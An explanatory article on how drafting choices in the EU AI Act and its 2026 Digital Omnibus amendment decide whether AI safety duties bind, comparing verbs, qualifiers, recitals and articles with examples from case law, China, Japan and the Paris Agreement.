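# How drafting choices in legislation decide whether AI safety obligations bind

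## What makes a legal duty bind, and how the AI Act was written

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI, in force since 1 August 2024. Recital 110, in the European Commission's online text, reports that international approaches have identified a need to pay attention to several risks from the most capable AI models, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Article 55, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers of these models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". A company can be fined for ignoring Article 55, but ignoring the recital breaks no law.

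Both sentences concern the same models, so the difference in effect comes from the drafting. A binding obligation is a duty that a named party must meet and that an authority or court can enforce. Whether a sentence creates one depends on six questions: whom it addresses, whether its verb requires action, exactly what the addressee must do, when the duty starts, what the penalty for a breach is, and who can enforce it.

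Article 55 answers each of these questions. It says that providers, the Act's word for those who develop and supply an AI system or model, "shall" assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Act defines these as risks that are specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The duty applies from 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of *Article 55*. Providers that breach it can be fined, but negotiators gave them a year's grace, according to a note on the final deal, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), so fines became possible only in August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, enforces the duty.

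The grammatical subject of the sentence in recital 110 is "international approaches". The sentence only describes what those approaches have identified, so no company can breach it. At most it may help a court decide what counts as a systemic risk.

Even Article 55 does not say how far a provider must reduce a risk, which leaves room to argue about how much mitigation is enough. By contrast, the same article requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and an official can check fairly easily whether a report arrived. A late starting date can also suspend an otherwise complete duty. The Act's rules for high-risk systems have specified since 2024 who must do what, and the penalty for failing to do it. But lawmakers have moved the rules' starting date to December 2027 at the earliest, so a provider that ignores them before they start does not breach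 them.

### The parts of an EU law

EU laws follow a standard order: title, preamble, enacting terms and, where necessary, annexes. The order comes from the Joint Practical Guide, a drafting manual shared by the three lawmaking institutions, the European Parliament, Council and Commission. Their *Joint Handbook for the Presentation and Drafting of Acts* (2023) reprints that order.

The preamble contains citations, which name the treaty provision that gives the EU power to act, and recitals, which are numbered paragraphs giving the reasons for the law. Rights and duties belong in the enacting terms, which are the articles. The Guide tells drafters to keep normative provisions and "political exhortations" out of recitals, but they do not always follow this rule. Recital 6 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) includes the sentence "AI should be a human-centric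 technology", which is hard to read as a reason for any particular article.

Annexes hold lists and technical detail, and they bind where an article refers to them. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, by the American law professors Kaminski and Selbst, notes that the AI Act relies heavily on annexes and that such detail is easier to update in an annex. The Commission can amend some of the Act's annexes by delegated act, without going through the full legislative process.

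Although the AI Act is a law about dangerous technology, its first recital concerns the functioning of the market, and much of it resembles the EU's rules for selling machinery or toys. The reason is the legal basis named in its citations. The EU has only the powers that its member states have conferred on it by treaty, and these don't include a general power to legislate about safety. The Act therefore rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concerns the internal market. Article 16, on personal data, supports certain rules on police use.

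The AI Act is also a regulation, so it binds companies and individuals directly. A directive instructs the member states to pass their own laws, within limits, and a company has a duty only once a national parliament or government has acted. The Joint Practical Guide illustrates the difference with a duty to keep records. The model sentence for a regulation is "Every company shall keep a register", and for a directive it is "Member States shall ensure that every company keeps a register". The company's task is nearly the same in both. Recommendations have no binding force, and under the Guide they should begin with words such as "It is recommended that Member States".

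National versions of a directive can also diverge. Kaminski and Selbst give the example of data protection, where national laws under a 1995 directive had become so fragmented that the EU replaced the directive in 2016 with a regulation, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

### From proposal to trilogue

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes new laws. The European Parliament, whose members are directly elected, and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, then decide on the proposal. After each has settled its own position, representatives of all three institutions meet behind closed doors to negotiate a single text, in what is called a trilogue.

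A trilogue has no formal power to adopt anything, but in practice most decisions are made there. *The European Parliament must in principle grant access* (2018), a General Court of the European Union press release on a case about secrecy in these talks, reports that trilogues are used in 70 to 80% of legislative procedures. The Court found that Parliament and Council then mostly adopt the result without substantial change.

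The AI Act went through five trilogues. The first took place on 14 June 2023, immediately after Parliament had voted on its position. By late October the negotiators had agreed on the less controversial parts and on the method for classifying systems as high-risk, but much of what decides whether a duty binds was still open. On 24 November, twelve days before the last trilogue, the Council's Presidency (the member state that chairs its meetings) listed twelve unresolved topics for member states' ambassadors, including fines, entry into force, general-purpose models and the Commission's later rule-making powers (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). The negotiators settled the remaining political issues in one session that began on 6 December and ran for three days. Officials then rewrote the recitals in January 2024 to fit the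 agreed articles.

Negotiators in a trilogue work from a four-column document. Row by row, the first three columns give the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position and the Council's position, and the fourth gives the provisional compromise or the Presidency's preliminary views. In the AI Act's version, green rows still had to be confirmed, and red rows needed a political decision. Notes under many of the agreed passages record whose text they came from. The Presidency added a fifth column for some of its own proposals.

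In the row for Article 1, the Commission's proposal has no general statement of purpose. Parliament added one, with a list of things to protect that included democracy, the rule of law and the environment, and the compromise kept a version of that list. But as the Council of the EU pointed out in a January 2024 note, every later reference to the risks the Act addresses covers only health, safety and fundamental rights, which is what the Council had wanted. Parliament's wider list therefore appears in the statement of purpose but not in the operative provisions on risk.

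Parliament wanted every deployer of a high-risk system (an organisation that uses the system under its own authority) to assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it. The Council's position contained no such duty. In a note accompanying the tables, the Presidency advised member states to accept a version that would be "relatively light and easy to comply with". It proposed to limit the duty to public bodies and private providers of services of general interest, and suggested replacing a six-week consultation with a notice to the authority. The final text added certain banks and insurers. It kept the word "shall", but the duty applied to far fewer organisations than Parliament had wanted.

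### Which papers became public

Under a policy that member states' ambassadors endorsed in July 2020, the Council publishes the papers from the beginning and end of a negotiation. The list in the Council's *Strengthening legislative transparency* (2020) includes its opening mandate, its final position and the letter that offers Parliament a deal. It also includes the trilogue table, but only with the institutions' initial positions, "not compromise proposals", which leaves out the fourth column. Anyone may ask for that column. Since the 2018 judgment, an institution that refuses must show a reasonably foreseeable, not merely hypothetical, risk that disclosure would specifically and actually undermine its decision-making.

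Luca Bertuzzi, technology editor of the news site Euractiv, published the agreed text of the AI Act on 22 January 2024, before its official release, in the last column of an 892-page four-column document. Laura Caroli, a senior adviser in the Parliament, shared a 258-page consolidated version shortly afterwards, as IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online* reported. Member states' representatives had reportedly received the document only the day before, according to the law firm Sidley's *Unofficial Final Text of EU AI Act Released* (2024). The Presidency officially circulated the final compromise on 26 January. Parliament's internal market committee published a consolidated text on 2 February, the day the ambassadors approved it, as DataGuidance noted in *EU: AI Act signed by Coreper* (2024).

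The Council marked its November and January notes "LIMITE", meaning restricted circulation, but both are now on its website. The outcome was published faster when the EU amended the Act in 2026. Negotiators reached agreement on 6 May, and the compromise text appeared a week later in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which cites the 2020 policy. The routinely published papers thus show each institution's starting position and the final agreement, but readers depend mostly on leaks, access requests and later releases for the steps in between.

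### What the Act contains and when it applies

Three groups of rules make up most of the Act. Article 5 prohibits certain practices, such as the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases and, with exceptions, emotion recognition at work and in schools. A much longer chapter covers high-risk AI systems, which may go on sale if they meet detailed requirements. These systems are either products or safety components covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. National authorities supervise most of them.

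The remaining group covers general-purpose AI models, which can serve many purposes and which other companies build into their own products. All providers of these models must keep technical documentation, and providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. Kaminski and Selbst describe these rules as a later addition that departs from the Act's product-safety core. The numbering shows the late addition, since Articles 51 to 56 of the published Act were Articles 52a to 52e in the January 2024 compromise.

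The main dates come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council agrees its position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament confirms its position; trilogues begin |
| 9 December 2023 | Council and Parliament reach a provisional agreement |
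| 13 March 2024 | Parliament adopts the text |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council gives final approval |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The prohibitions start to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | The rules on general-purpose models start to apply |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI |
| 7 May 2026 | The Council announces a provisional agreement on the Omnibus |
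| 16 and 29 June 2026 | Parliament and then the Council adopt it |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is the first substantive amendment to the Act. It postponed most of the high-risk rules, added a prohibition and changed the wording of several duties. The reasons in its recitals include delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The regulation was published on 24 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It took effect six days before many of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

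### The drafters' own warning

Lawmakers who cannot agree sometimes choose words that each side can read its own way. The Joint Practical Guide warns in point 1.3 that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, may interpret an unclear provision restrictively, and that the result will then be "the opposite of what was intended" by those who used the ambiguity to settle the negotiation.

The Guide cites a 1999 judgment, *ARD v Pro Sieben*, about how often a German television channel could interrupt films with advertising. An EU directive tied the number of breaks to a film's scheduled duration but left unclear whether that duration included the breaks. The Court held that a restriction on broadcasters must be read narrowly if it is not clearly worded. Advertising time therefore counted towards the film's duration, which allowed more breaks.

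The Guide also gives an example of bad drafting, which introduces a compulsory product-labelling system but then lets any member state apply it "merely on an optional basis" to products sold on its own territory. The wording reads like a compromise that two opposing delegations could both accept.

The warning matters especially for safety law, because a safety duty restricts what a company may do. If a court reads vague restrictions narrowly, the vagueness favours the company. A narrow reading is possible but not certain, since the Guide says only "may", and Kaminski and Selbst stress that the Court also interprets a law in light of its declared purpose. A provider contesting a fine under Article 55 could argue that "mitigate" is too unclear to support a heavy duty because no level is specified. The Commission could answer that the Act's stated purpose includes a high level of protection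 of health and safety.

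## Verbs and qualifiers: shall, may, ensure, support, encourage

Whether a sentence in an EU law creates a duty depends largely on its verb. EASA's *Where can I find guidance on the use of ‘shall’, ‘must’, ‘should’* (2023), a help page from the EU's aviation safety agency, refers readers to the Joint Practical Guide and to the English Style Guide of the Commission's translation department. The articles of a law use "shall" for a duty, "shall not" for a prohibition and "may" for a permission, while recitals use "should".

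These conventions do not bind lawmakers. The foreword to the drafting handbook of the European Parliament, Council and Commission calls it a "toolbox" for drafters that does not bind the political bodies. A minister can therefore get a softer verb into an article if the other negotiators agree.

### Duties, permissions and definitions

Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, catalogued the Act's wording for duties, prohibitions and permissions to prepare a translation into formal logic, so that software could one day help check compliance. In the catalogue, duties use "shall", as in Article 8, which says high-risk systems "shall comply" with the Act's requirements. Prohibitions often use "shall not". For example, an importer with sufficient reason to think a high-risk system breaks the rules "shall not place the system on the market" until it conforms. Permissions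 use "may" or "is empowered to".

Article 6 of the AI Act shows how much can depend on whether a provision creates a power or a duty. It lets some systems in sensitive areas escape the high-risk label if they meet one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. In the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, the Commission "is empowered to" add or modify conditions, given evidence that the systems concerned are harmless. But it "shall" delete a condition where evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain the level of protection. The Commission can therefore choose whether to loosen the rule, but must tighten it when the evidence requires. This duty is weaker than it looks because the Commission also judges the evidence.

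Sometimes a new draft only changes "shall" to "may". In 2025, the Commission proposed that authorities "shall" support the joint running of regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments for testing new systems. The Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2026), a draft of 5 March, uses "may" instead, which would let an authority decline without breaching any obligation.

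"Shall" does not always create a duty either. Lawniczak notes that it can also establish or define something. The European Parliament and Council added three sentences of this kind to Article 6 in 2026. One provides that systems used solely for purposes such as convenience or service efficiency, with no bearing on safety, "shall not qualify as safety components". Another provides that systems whose failure would endanger health and safety "shall qualify". These sentences require nobody to do anything, so nobody can breach them. They can still matter more than a duty, because a product's AI component that falls outside the definition may not be subject to the high-risk requirements at all.

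One way to test whether "shall" imposes an obligation is to ask who would be in breach if the sentence were ignored. A provider that ignored "providers shall take corrective action" would be in breach. No one could breach "this Regulation shall enter into force on the third day", where "shall enter" means the same as "enters".

### Duties that depend on a breach or a belief

Some duties apply only when something goes wrong. Article 20 requires providers to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system they have supplied if they "consider or have reason to consider" that it does not conform to the Act. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation because it arises when someone has failed in an earlier duty, here the duty to supply a compliant system.

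Duties that apply when another duty has been breached are hard to formalise. Suppose that a system ought to comply, and that providers ought not to recall systems that do. In the simplest formal logic of obligation, it follows that the provider ought not to recall the system. But if the system does not in fact comply, Article 20 requires the provider to act, and the two conclusions conflict. Lawniczak avoided this problem with a logic that separates what ought ideally to happen from what ought to happen in the actual situation. Standard proof software using this logic could draw correct conclusions about selected examples from the Act.

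In practice, Article 20 gives enforcement authorities another breach to pursue. A provider that supplied a defective system in good faith commits a separate breach if it then learns of the defect and does nothing, and that breach may be easier to prove.

As Lawniczak points out, the duty is triggered by the provider's belief, not the actual state of the system. The duty can therefore arise without any earlier breach. A provider with good reason to think that its system fails the requirements must act at once, even if later tests show that the system met them. The words "have reason to consider" also prevent a provider from avoiding the duty by ignoring evidence. An authority can rely on complaints, test results and incident logs from which the provider's managers would have learned of the problem, without having to show what they actually thought.

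One party's breach can also create a duty for another. Under Article 36, if a certification body no longer meets the Act's requirements, the national authority that designated it "shall restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation as appropriate".

### Duties of result and duties of effort

Lawyers, especially in continental Europe, distinguish a duty of result from a duty of effort. A party breaches a duty of result whenever it fails to reach the required outcome, as when a courier who promised delivery by noon arrives late. A party meets a duty of effort by taking suitable measures, whatever the outcome, so a surgeon who treats a patient carefully has normally met the duty even if the patient is not cured.

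Whether a duty is one of result or of effort decides what a regulator must prove. Under a duty of result, the regulator compares the outcome with the requirement. The company's diligence may reduce a fine, but the company is still in breach. Under a duty of effort, a bad outcome does not prove a breach by itself. The regulator must also work out which measures would have been suitable for this company at the time, given the risks, the costs and the available technology, and show that the company fell short of them.

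The EU's GDPR, for example, requires organisations to protect personal data with "appropriate" technical and organisational measures. Hackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's tax agency in 2019, and data on millions of people appeared online. In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the break-in did not by itself prove that the agency's measures were inappropriate, which is the typical result under a duty of effort. But the Court also held that, when a victim claims damages, the agency has to prove that its measures were appropriate, because the GDPR makes organisations responsible for demonstrating compliance. A duty of effort can be quite demanding if the company carries the burden of proof.

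The verb "ensure" usually indicates a duty to achieve a result, but the words around it can change that. Article 23 of the AI Act provides that importers "shall ensure" that a high-risk system conforms to the Act "by verifying" a list of points, such as whether the provider has carried out the required assessment. An importer that has checked every item has a good argument that it met the duty, even if the system later proves defective. Without the "by verifying" clause, that argument would be much harder to make.

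A drafter can weaken the duty further by moving "ensure" away from "shall". Under "shall ensure that staff are competent", the company must have competent staff. Under "shall take measures to ensure that staff are competent", it must only take measures aimed at competence. "Take measures to support" makes even that aim more modest, and "encourage others to take measures" requires nothing of the others.

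### What qualifiers do to a "shall"

Qualifiers limit a duty without removing it. Lawniczak lists examples from the AI Act, such as "strictly necessary" and "to the extent to which", and observes that they make a statement true to a degree instead of simply true or false. The paper suggests handling them with fuzzy logic, which assigns each statement a value between 0 and 1. The experiments so far cover duties, prohibitions and permissions but not vagueness. A court has to deal with that vagueness, because it must decide whether a company breached the duty.

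How much a qualifier weakens a duty depends on which words it modifies. In Article 20, "as appropriate" follows a list of remedies (correction, withdrawal, disabling or recall). It gives the provider some choice among them but does not let the provider decide that doing nothing is appropriate.

Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. The marking technique must also be effective, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". This qualifier applies to the quality of the marking, so a provider that marks nothing cannot easily rely on it. A provider whose marks disappear when a user crops the picture can argue that nobody knows how to do better. That argument weakens as the technology improves, so the duty can become stricter without any amendment to the law.

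Some qualifiers come with a minimum requirement. Under the amended Article 17, the quality management required of providers of high-risk systems is proportionate to the size of their organisation, but providers "shall, in any event, respect the degree of rigour" needed for their systems to comply. A small company may therefore keep simpler procedures, as long as its systems still comply.

The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" can even make a rule stricter. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council prohibited AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If the ban covered only systems intended for this purpose, a provider of a general image generator could reply that it never intended any such thing. The final text therefore also covers systems for which such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".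 In that case, however, an authority has several things to prove:

- The system's design, training, capabilities or user interface make the output foreseeable and reproducible.
- Users can obtain it without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" the output and to correct misuse that users report or the provider observes.

The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) records suggestions member states made in February that would have required different evidence. France proposed to ban systems "designed to" generate such material, which would have made the provider's design central. Spain's version covered systems with the "objective, or the effect" of creating a false appearance, but only where this caused significant harm to the person depicted or was reasonably likely to. Under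 the adopted wording, the dispute is about the quality of the safeguards, and nobody has to prove harm to a particular person. Recital 12 makes that dispute a little easier for providers, since reducing the likelihood of such output is less demanding than reliably preventing it. The recital treats safeguards as adequate if they follow the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" that likelihood.

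A qualifier that limits a permission works against the company. The new Article 4a lets companies process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias in AI systems. The Commission's proposal allowed this where "necessary", but the final text allows it only where "strictly necessary". Belgium asked for an explanation that companies must give priority to other technical solutions. France objected to the restrictions on systems outside the high-risk category, arguing that they would discourage companies from correcting bias early. Both countries assume that the qualifier has practical consequences, and they are probably right, because a company relying on the permission has to justify what it did.

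### Article 4: from "ensure" to "support"

The clearest example of these choices is Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI systems in an informed way and be aware of AI's opportunities and risks. The article is a few lines long, and between November 2025 and July 2026 the institutions wrote four competing versions of it.

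The 2024 text begins "Providers and deployers of AI systems shall take measures". The duty it places on them is to take measures "to ensure" a "sufficient level of AI literacy", which the text does not define. "To ensure" alone would suggest a fairly strict duty, but "to their best extent" limits it to what the company can manage. The people to be trained are staff and others who operate or use AI systems on the company's behalf. The company must take account of their knowledge and experience, the context in which they use the systems and the people affected.

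The old article on AI literacy already imposed a duty of effort. Many summaries leave out "to their best extent" and describe a duty to ensure that staff are AI-literate. The 2026 amendment set out to soften the article, but its Recital 8 also overstates the old duty. It describes an obligation "to ensure AI literacy of their staff", which omits both "take measures" and "to their best extent".

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to keep "shall" but move the duty from companies to itself and the Member States. Under its text, "The Commission and Member States shall encourage" providers and deployers to take such measures. The proposal also dropped "to their best extent", which made the standard for companies look stricter, though they would have been free to ignore it. The Commission explained in the draft recital that one solution does not suit every kind of company and that the duty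 burdened smaller ones in particular.

The authorities' duty to encourage would also have been hard to enforce. Encouragement can consist of a web page or a speech, so a court seems unlikely to find that a government had encouraged too little.

Estonia opposed the shift in February 2026. It argued that people in all roles need digital skills, and that authorities should support companies in meeting the obligation instead of taking it over. The Council of the EU nevertheless kept "encourage" in its March draft and added a reminder that providers and deployers of high-risk systems "are subject to specific obligations" on training under two other articles. Those articles already contained the duties, so neither adding the reminder nor later deleting it changed them.

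Parliament restored the duty on companies. The Council had adopted its mandate on 13 March, and Parliament adopted its position on 26 March (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Parliament's vote was 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). Under Parliament's version, providers and deployers "shall take measures to support the improvement" of AI literacy. A further sentence clarified that they did not have to guarantee any individual's level of literacy.

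The trilogue settled on wording close to Parliament's text. In the negotiating table of 8 May, the European Parliament and Council replaced "improvement" with "development". They kept the sentence about guarantees but reworded it to say that the obligation "shall not be understood as requiring" companies to guarantee a specific level. By July this had become "does not require". The "shall" had imposed no duty on anyone, and removing it changed nothing in law.

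| Version | Who must act | Required action | What an authority must prove against a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 2024 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure sufficient literacy, to their best extent | It could have done more to bring staff to a sufficient level |
| Commission, November 2025 | Commission and member states | Encourage companies to take measures | Nothing it can prove would be a breach |
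| Council, March 2026 | Commission and member states | Encourage companies to take measures within their roles | Nothing it can prove would be a breach |
| Parliament, March 2026 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the improvement of literacy | It took no measures that could support improvement |
| Final text, July 2026 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the development of literacy | It took no measures that could support development |

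The changes between 2024 and 2026 make little difference to a company that does nothing, which breaches both the old article and the new one, or to a company that trains its staff seriously, which complies with both. The explicit statement that companies need not guarantee results mostly confirms what "to their best extent" already implied.

The difference matters for companies that do very little. Suppose a bank uses AI in many departments and sends its employees a ten-minute video once a year. Under the 2024 text, an authority could have argued that the employees' knowledge was not "sufficient" for their work, and that a bank with such resources had not acted "to its best extent". The second phrase protected companies that tried hard and failed, but it also required more of those with more resources. Both expressions are gone, so the bank can now say that the video is a measure and supports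 the development of literacy.

The authority could still argue that a company breaches the duty if it chooses a measure without regard to its employees' knowledge or the context in which they use the systems, since the new article, like the old one, obliges companies to consider both. But this argument is about whether the company chose its measures sensibly, and no longer about whether the staff know enough. The amendment removed the standard against which an authority could measure the company's effort. This made the duty harder to enforce, though the Commission's proposal would have weakened enforcement much more. Whether a breach can lead to a fine depends on the Act's penalty provisions.

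The new Article 4 also gives duties to authorities. The Commission and member states "shall support and facilitate" companies' efforts, which is about as hard to enforce as encouragement. But the Commission "shall publish practical examples" of how to comply, and this is the easiest duty in the article to verify because anyone can check whether the examples have been published. The examples may restore part of what the amendment removed, since a company that does far less than any of them describes will have to explain why.

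### China, Japan and the Paris Agreement

Chinese regulators made a similar change within three months, replacing a duty to achieve a result with a duty to make an effort. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on generative AI that made providers responsible for their training data and required them to be able to guarantee that it was true, accurate, objective and diverse. Anyone training a model on billions of web pages would have breached this requirement from the start, since some of those pages are false. The final version, published in July 2023, requires providers to take effective measures to raise the quality of training data and to improve its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity.

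The rule on generated content was softened in the same way. The draft required the content to be true and accurate, while the final text requires effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make it more accurate and reliable. The final text still prohibits generating content that Chinese law bans, such as incitement to subvert state power. A provider can therefore answer a complaint about factual errors by pointing to its efforts, but the text doesn't allow that answer for banned political content.

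Japan's AI Promotion Act, which its parliament passed in May 2025, shows that a firm verb is not enough to create a binding safety obligation. Under Article 7, businesses that develop, supply or use AI are to endeavour to make their operations more efficient and to create new industries through the active use of AI. They *must* cooperate with the measures that national and local governments take under the Act. The duty to endeavour concerns using AI rather than making it safe, and the firmer duty to cooperate requires nothing until a government asks for something. The Act sets no penalties, though the government may investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give businesses guidance and advice.

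Duties to endeavour are an established tool in Japanese law, and the legislature sometimes replaces them with binding ones. The Equal Employment Opportunity Act of 1985 required employers to endeavour to treat women equally in recruitment and promotion, and a 1997 amendment prohibited discrimination in both. A legislature may choose a soft verb because it expects to substitute a stronger one later, but it is not obliged to do so.

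The best-known dispute over a single verb arose on the last day of the Paris climate conference, 12 December 2015. The final draft of Article 4.4 provided that developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead by setting economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. The parallel sentence on developing countries used "should". The United States government objected because a new binding duty on emissions might have required the Senate's consent, which it had no prospect of winning. Conference officials read out the change to "should" in a list of technical corrections, and the delegates adopted the agreement soon afterwards.

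Changing "shall" to "should" in Article 4.4 of the Paris Agreement removed a legal duty, but it also allowed the United States to join by the president's decision alone. With "shall," the agreement might have bound fewer countries. Article 4.2 still says that each party "shall" prepare and communicate successive climate plans, and that parties "shall" pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving them. In its advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice classed the duty to prepare and communicate plans as a duty of result. It classed the duty to pursue measures as a duty of conduct, which requires effort, and held that states must meet it with stringent diligence. The "should" in Article 4.4 gives a court much less basis for finding a legal duty.

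### Would "must" be clearer?

Many specialists in legal drafting want to abolish "shall", mainly because it has too many meanings. It can impose a duty, define a term or announce a future event, as it does in the AI Act, and careless drafters also use it to mean "may" or "should". The US Supreme Court remarked on this confusion in *Gutierrez de Martinez v. Lamagno* (1995). Hardly anyone uses "shall" for commands in ordinary speech, so the people who have to obey a law may misread it. "Must" has one obvious meaning, and Australian federal drafters switched to it decades ago. Their British counterparts now avoid "shall" as well.

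A familiar word with settled case law can be safer than a clear word without any. When American rule-makers rewrote the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure in 2007, they replaced "shall" throughout with "must", "should" or "may". They chose "should" for Rule 56, which governs when a judge decides a case without a trial. Lawyers disagreed about whether this changed the judge's duty, and neither "must" nor "should" fitted the existing case law. The rule-makers restored "shall" in 2010.

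"Must" can also mislead in the negative, because "must not" forbids an action, whereas "need not" makes it optional. In formalising Article 20, Lawniczak wrote that the provider of a compliant system "must not" take corrective action, but acknowledged in a footnote that "need not" might be the better reading.

A further objection applies to the EU, where the Act exists in 24 equally authentic official languages, several of which have no equivalent of the English dispute over "shall" and "must". The French version of Article 4 uses the plain present tense, saying that providers and deployers "prennent des mesures" (literally "take measures"). Switching to "must" in English would leave the French unchanged, and companies could then argue that "shall" in older laws means something weaker.

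The reform would help most with sentences that define things, because drafters would have to notice that they were not imposing a duty and write "does not qualify" instead of "shall not qualify". It would have done little for Article 4. All five versions contain "shall", but two of them required nothing of companies, and "the Commission and Member States must encourage" would still have imposed no duty on companies.

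## Recitals and articles: where a sentence stands in the text

A sentence in a recital creates no duty, even if it names a company and specifies exactly what it must do. The AI Act has 180 recitals and 113 articles, and some of its best-known ideas appear only in the recitals or moved there during the negotiations. The Court of Justice worked out the legal effect of recitals in disputes about cattle and cheese, long before anyone drafted a law on AI.

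### The rule in Nilsson and Deutsches Milch-Kontor

The leading case, the Court of Justice's *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), began as a criminal trial in Helsingborg, Sweden. Prosecutors charged three people over the insemination of cows with semen from Belgian Blue bulls, a heavily muscled breed whose calves more often need a Caesarean delivery. Swedish rules prohibited breeding likely to cause suffering. But an EU directive barred member states from restricting the use of a pure-bred bull's semen once another member state had accepted the bull based on set tests, and Belgium had accepted these bulls. The Swedish court asked whether the directive's preamble allowed an exception, since its fourth recital contained the words "any impairment of the pedigree must be avoided".

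The Court answered that a preamble "has no binding legal force" and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. The recital used "must", which is stronger than the "should" of most modern recitals, but this made no difference. The judges still read the recital alongside the directive and found no contradiction, because the tests were the directive's way of keeping bulls with hereditary defects out of breeding.

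The second case concerned a German company that exported cheese to Yugoslavia in January 1990 and collected an EU export subsidy. Five years later, the Hamburg customs office demanded the money back because the cheese was meant for processing. According to a recital in the regulation that fixed the subsidies, their level "is calculated for products intended for direct consumption". In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), the Court of Justice held that the exporter could still qualify if the type and composition of its cheese matched a product code on the subsidy list. The court repeated the rule from *Nilsson* and added that nobody can rely on a recital to interpret an article in a manner "clearly contrary" to its wording.

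Because of the word "clearly", a court may still use a recital to choose between two tenable meanings of an article, but a recital cannot change an article that has only one. In both court cases, the recital would have helped a public authority restrict what a private party could do or receive, and the authority's side lost. A regulator that tried to fine an AI company for disregarding a recital would be in the same position.

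### What the drafting manual asks for

Recitals exist because the EU treaties require legal acts to state their reasons, which lets courts check that lawmakers had reasons for the act. Under Guideline 10 of the Joint Practical Guide, recitals should therefore contain no rules and give concise reasons for the main provisions, in non-mandatory language that readers cannot confuse with the articles.

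Guideline 12 of the European Union's Guide likewise restricts articles, which must not contain wishes or political declarations. The Guide illustrates the mistake with an article under which public authorities "should" set an example by favouring products with an eco-label. According to the Guide, this expresses a desire and imposes no obligation, so it belongs in a communication or a recommendation.

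The same guideline discourages restating existing rules, since any difference in wording may suggest that lawmakers intended a different result. The Council's draft article on AI literacy contained such a restatement, a reminder about training duties.

A misplaced rule can still bind. Guideline 14 warns against putting rules in definitions, where readers may overlook them. It gives the example of a ship-safety law whose definition of "complaint" also prohibited revealing the complainant's identity to the ship's master or owner. That prohibition binds because definitions are part of the articles. In a recital, the same words would at most have influenced how a court read another provision.

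Drafters often break Guideline 10, apparently because a recital can serve as a compromise in negotiations. An institution that cannot get a rule into the articles may accept a recital instead. The recital gives it something to show its supporters and a passage that lawyers can cite later, while the institution that opposed the rule avoids a new obligation.

### How a recital can influence a judgment

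EU judges interpret a provision by its wording, its context and the purpose of the law, and recitals are the obvious place to look for that purpose. In *Casa Fleischhandel* (1989), the Court of Justice said that a recital may help to interpret a rule but cannot itself be one.

*Planet49* (2019) shows how much a recital can contribute. A company running an online lottery had used a pre-ticked box to ask users to accept cookies. The GDPR's articles define consent as an unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Recital 32 adds that silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity should not count as consent. The Court cited the recital in holding that the company had not obtained valid consent. The recital left the company with almost no argument, though the definition alone would probably have led to the same result, since leaving a box ticked is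 hardly an action.

A recital cannot create an obligation where the articles contain nothing for it to explain. Recital 71 of the GDPR, on decisions taken by automated means, states that such a measure "should not concern a child", but no article repeats this. In joint guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities concluded that this omission meant there was no absolute prohibition. They still recommended that companies should not, as a rule, make such decisions about children. A company that disregards this advice needs a good reason, but departing from the recital does not in itself break the law.

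### A right to an explanation in the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect them, such as a computer's refusal of a loan. There are exceptions, including for contracts and consent, but a company relying on either of these must take suitable measures to protect the person, including "at least" the right to have a human intervene, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. The longer list in Recital 71 also includes the well-known right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

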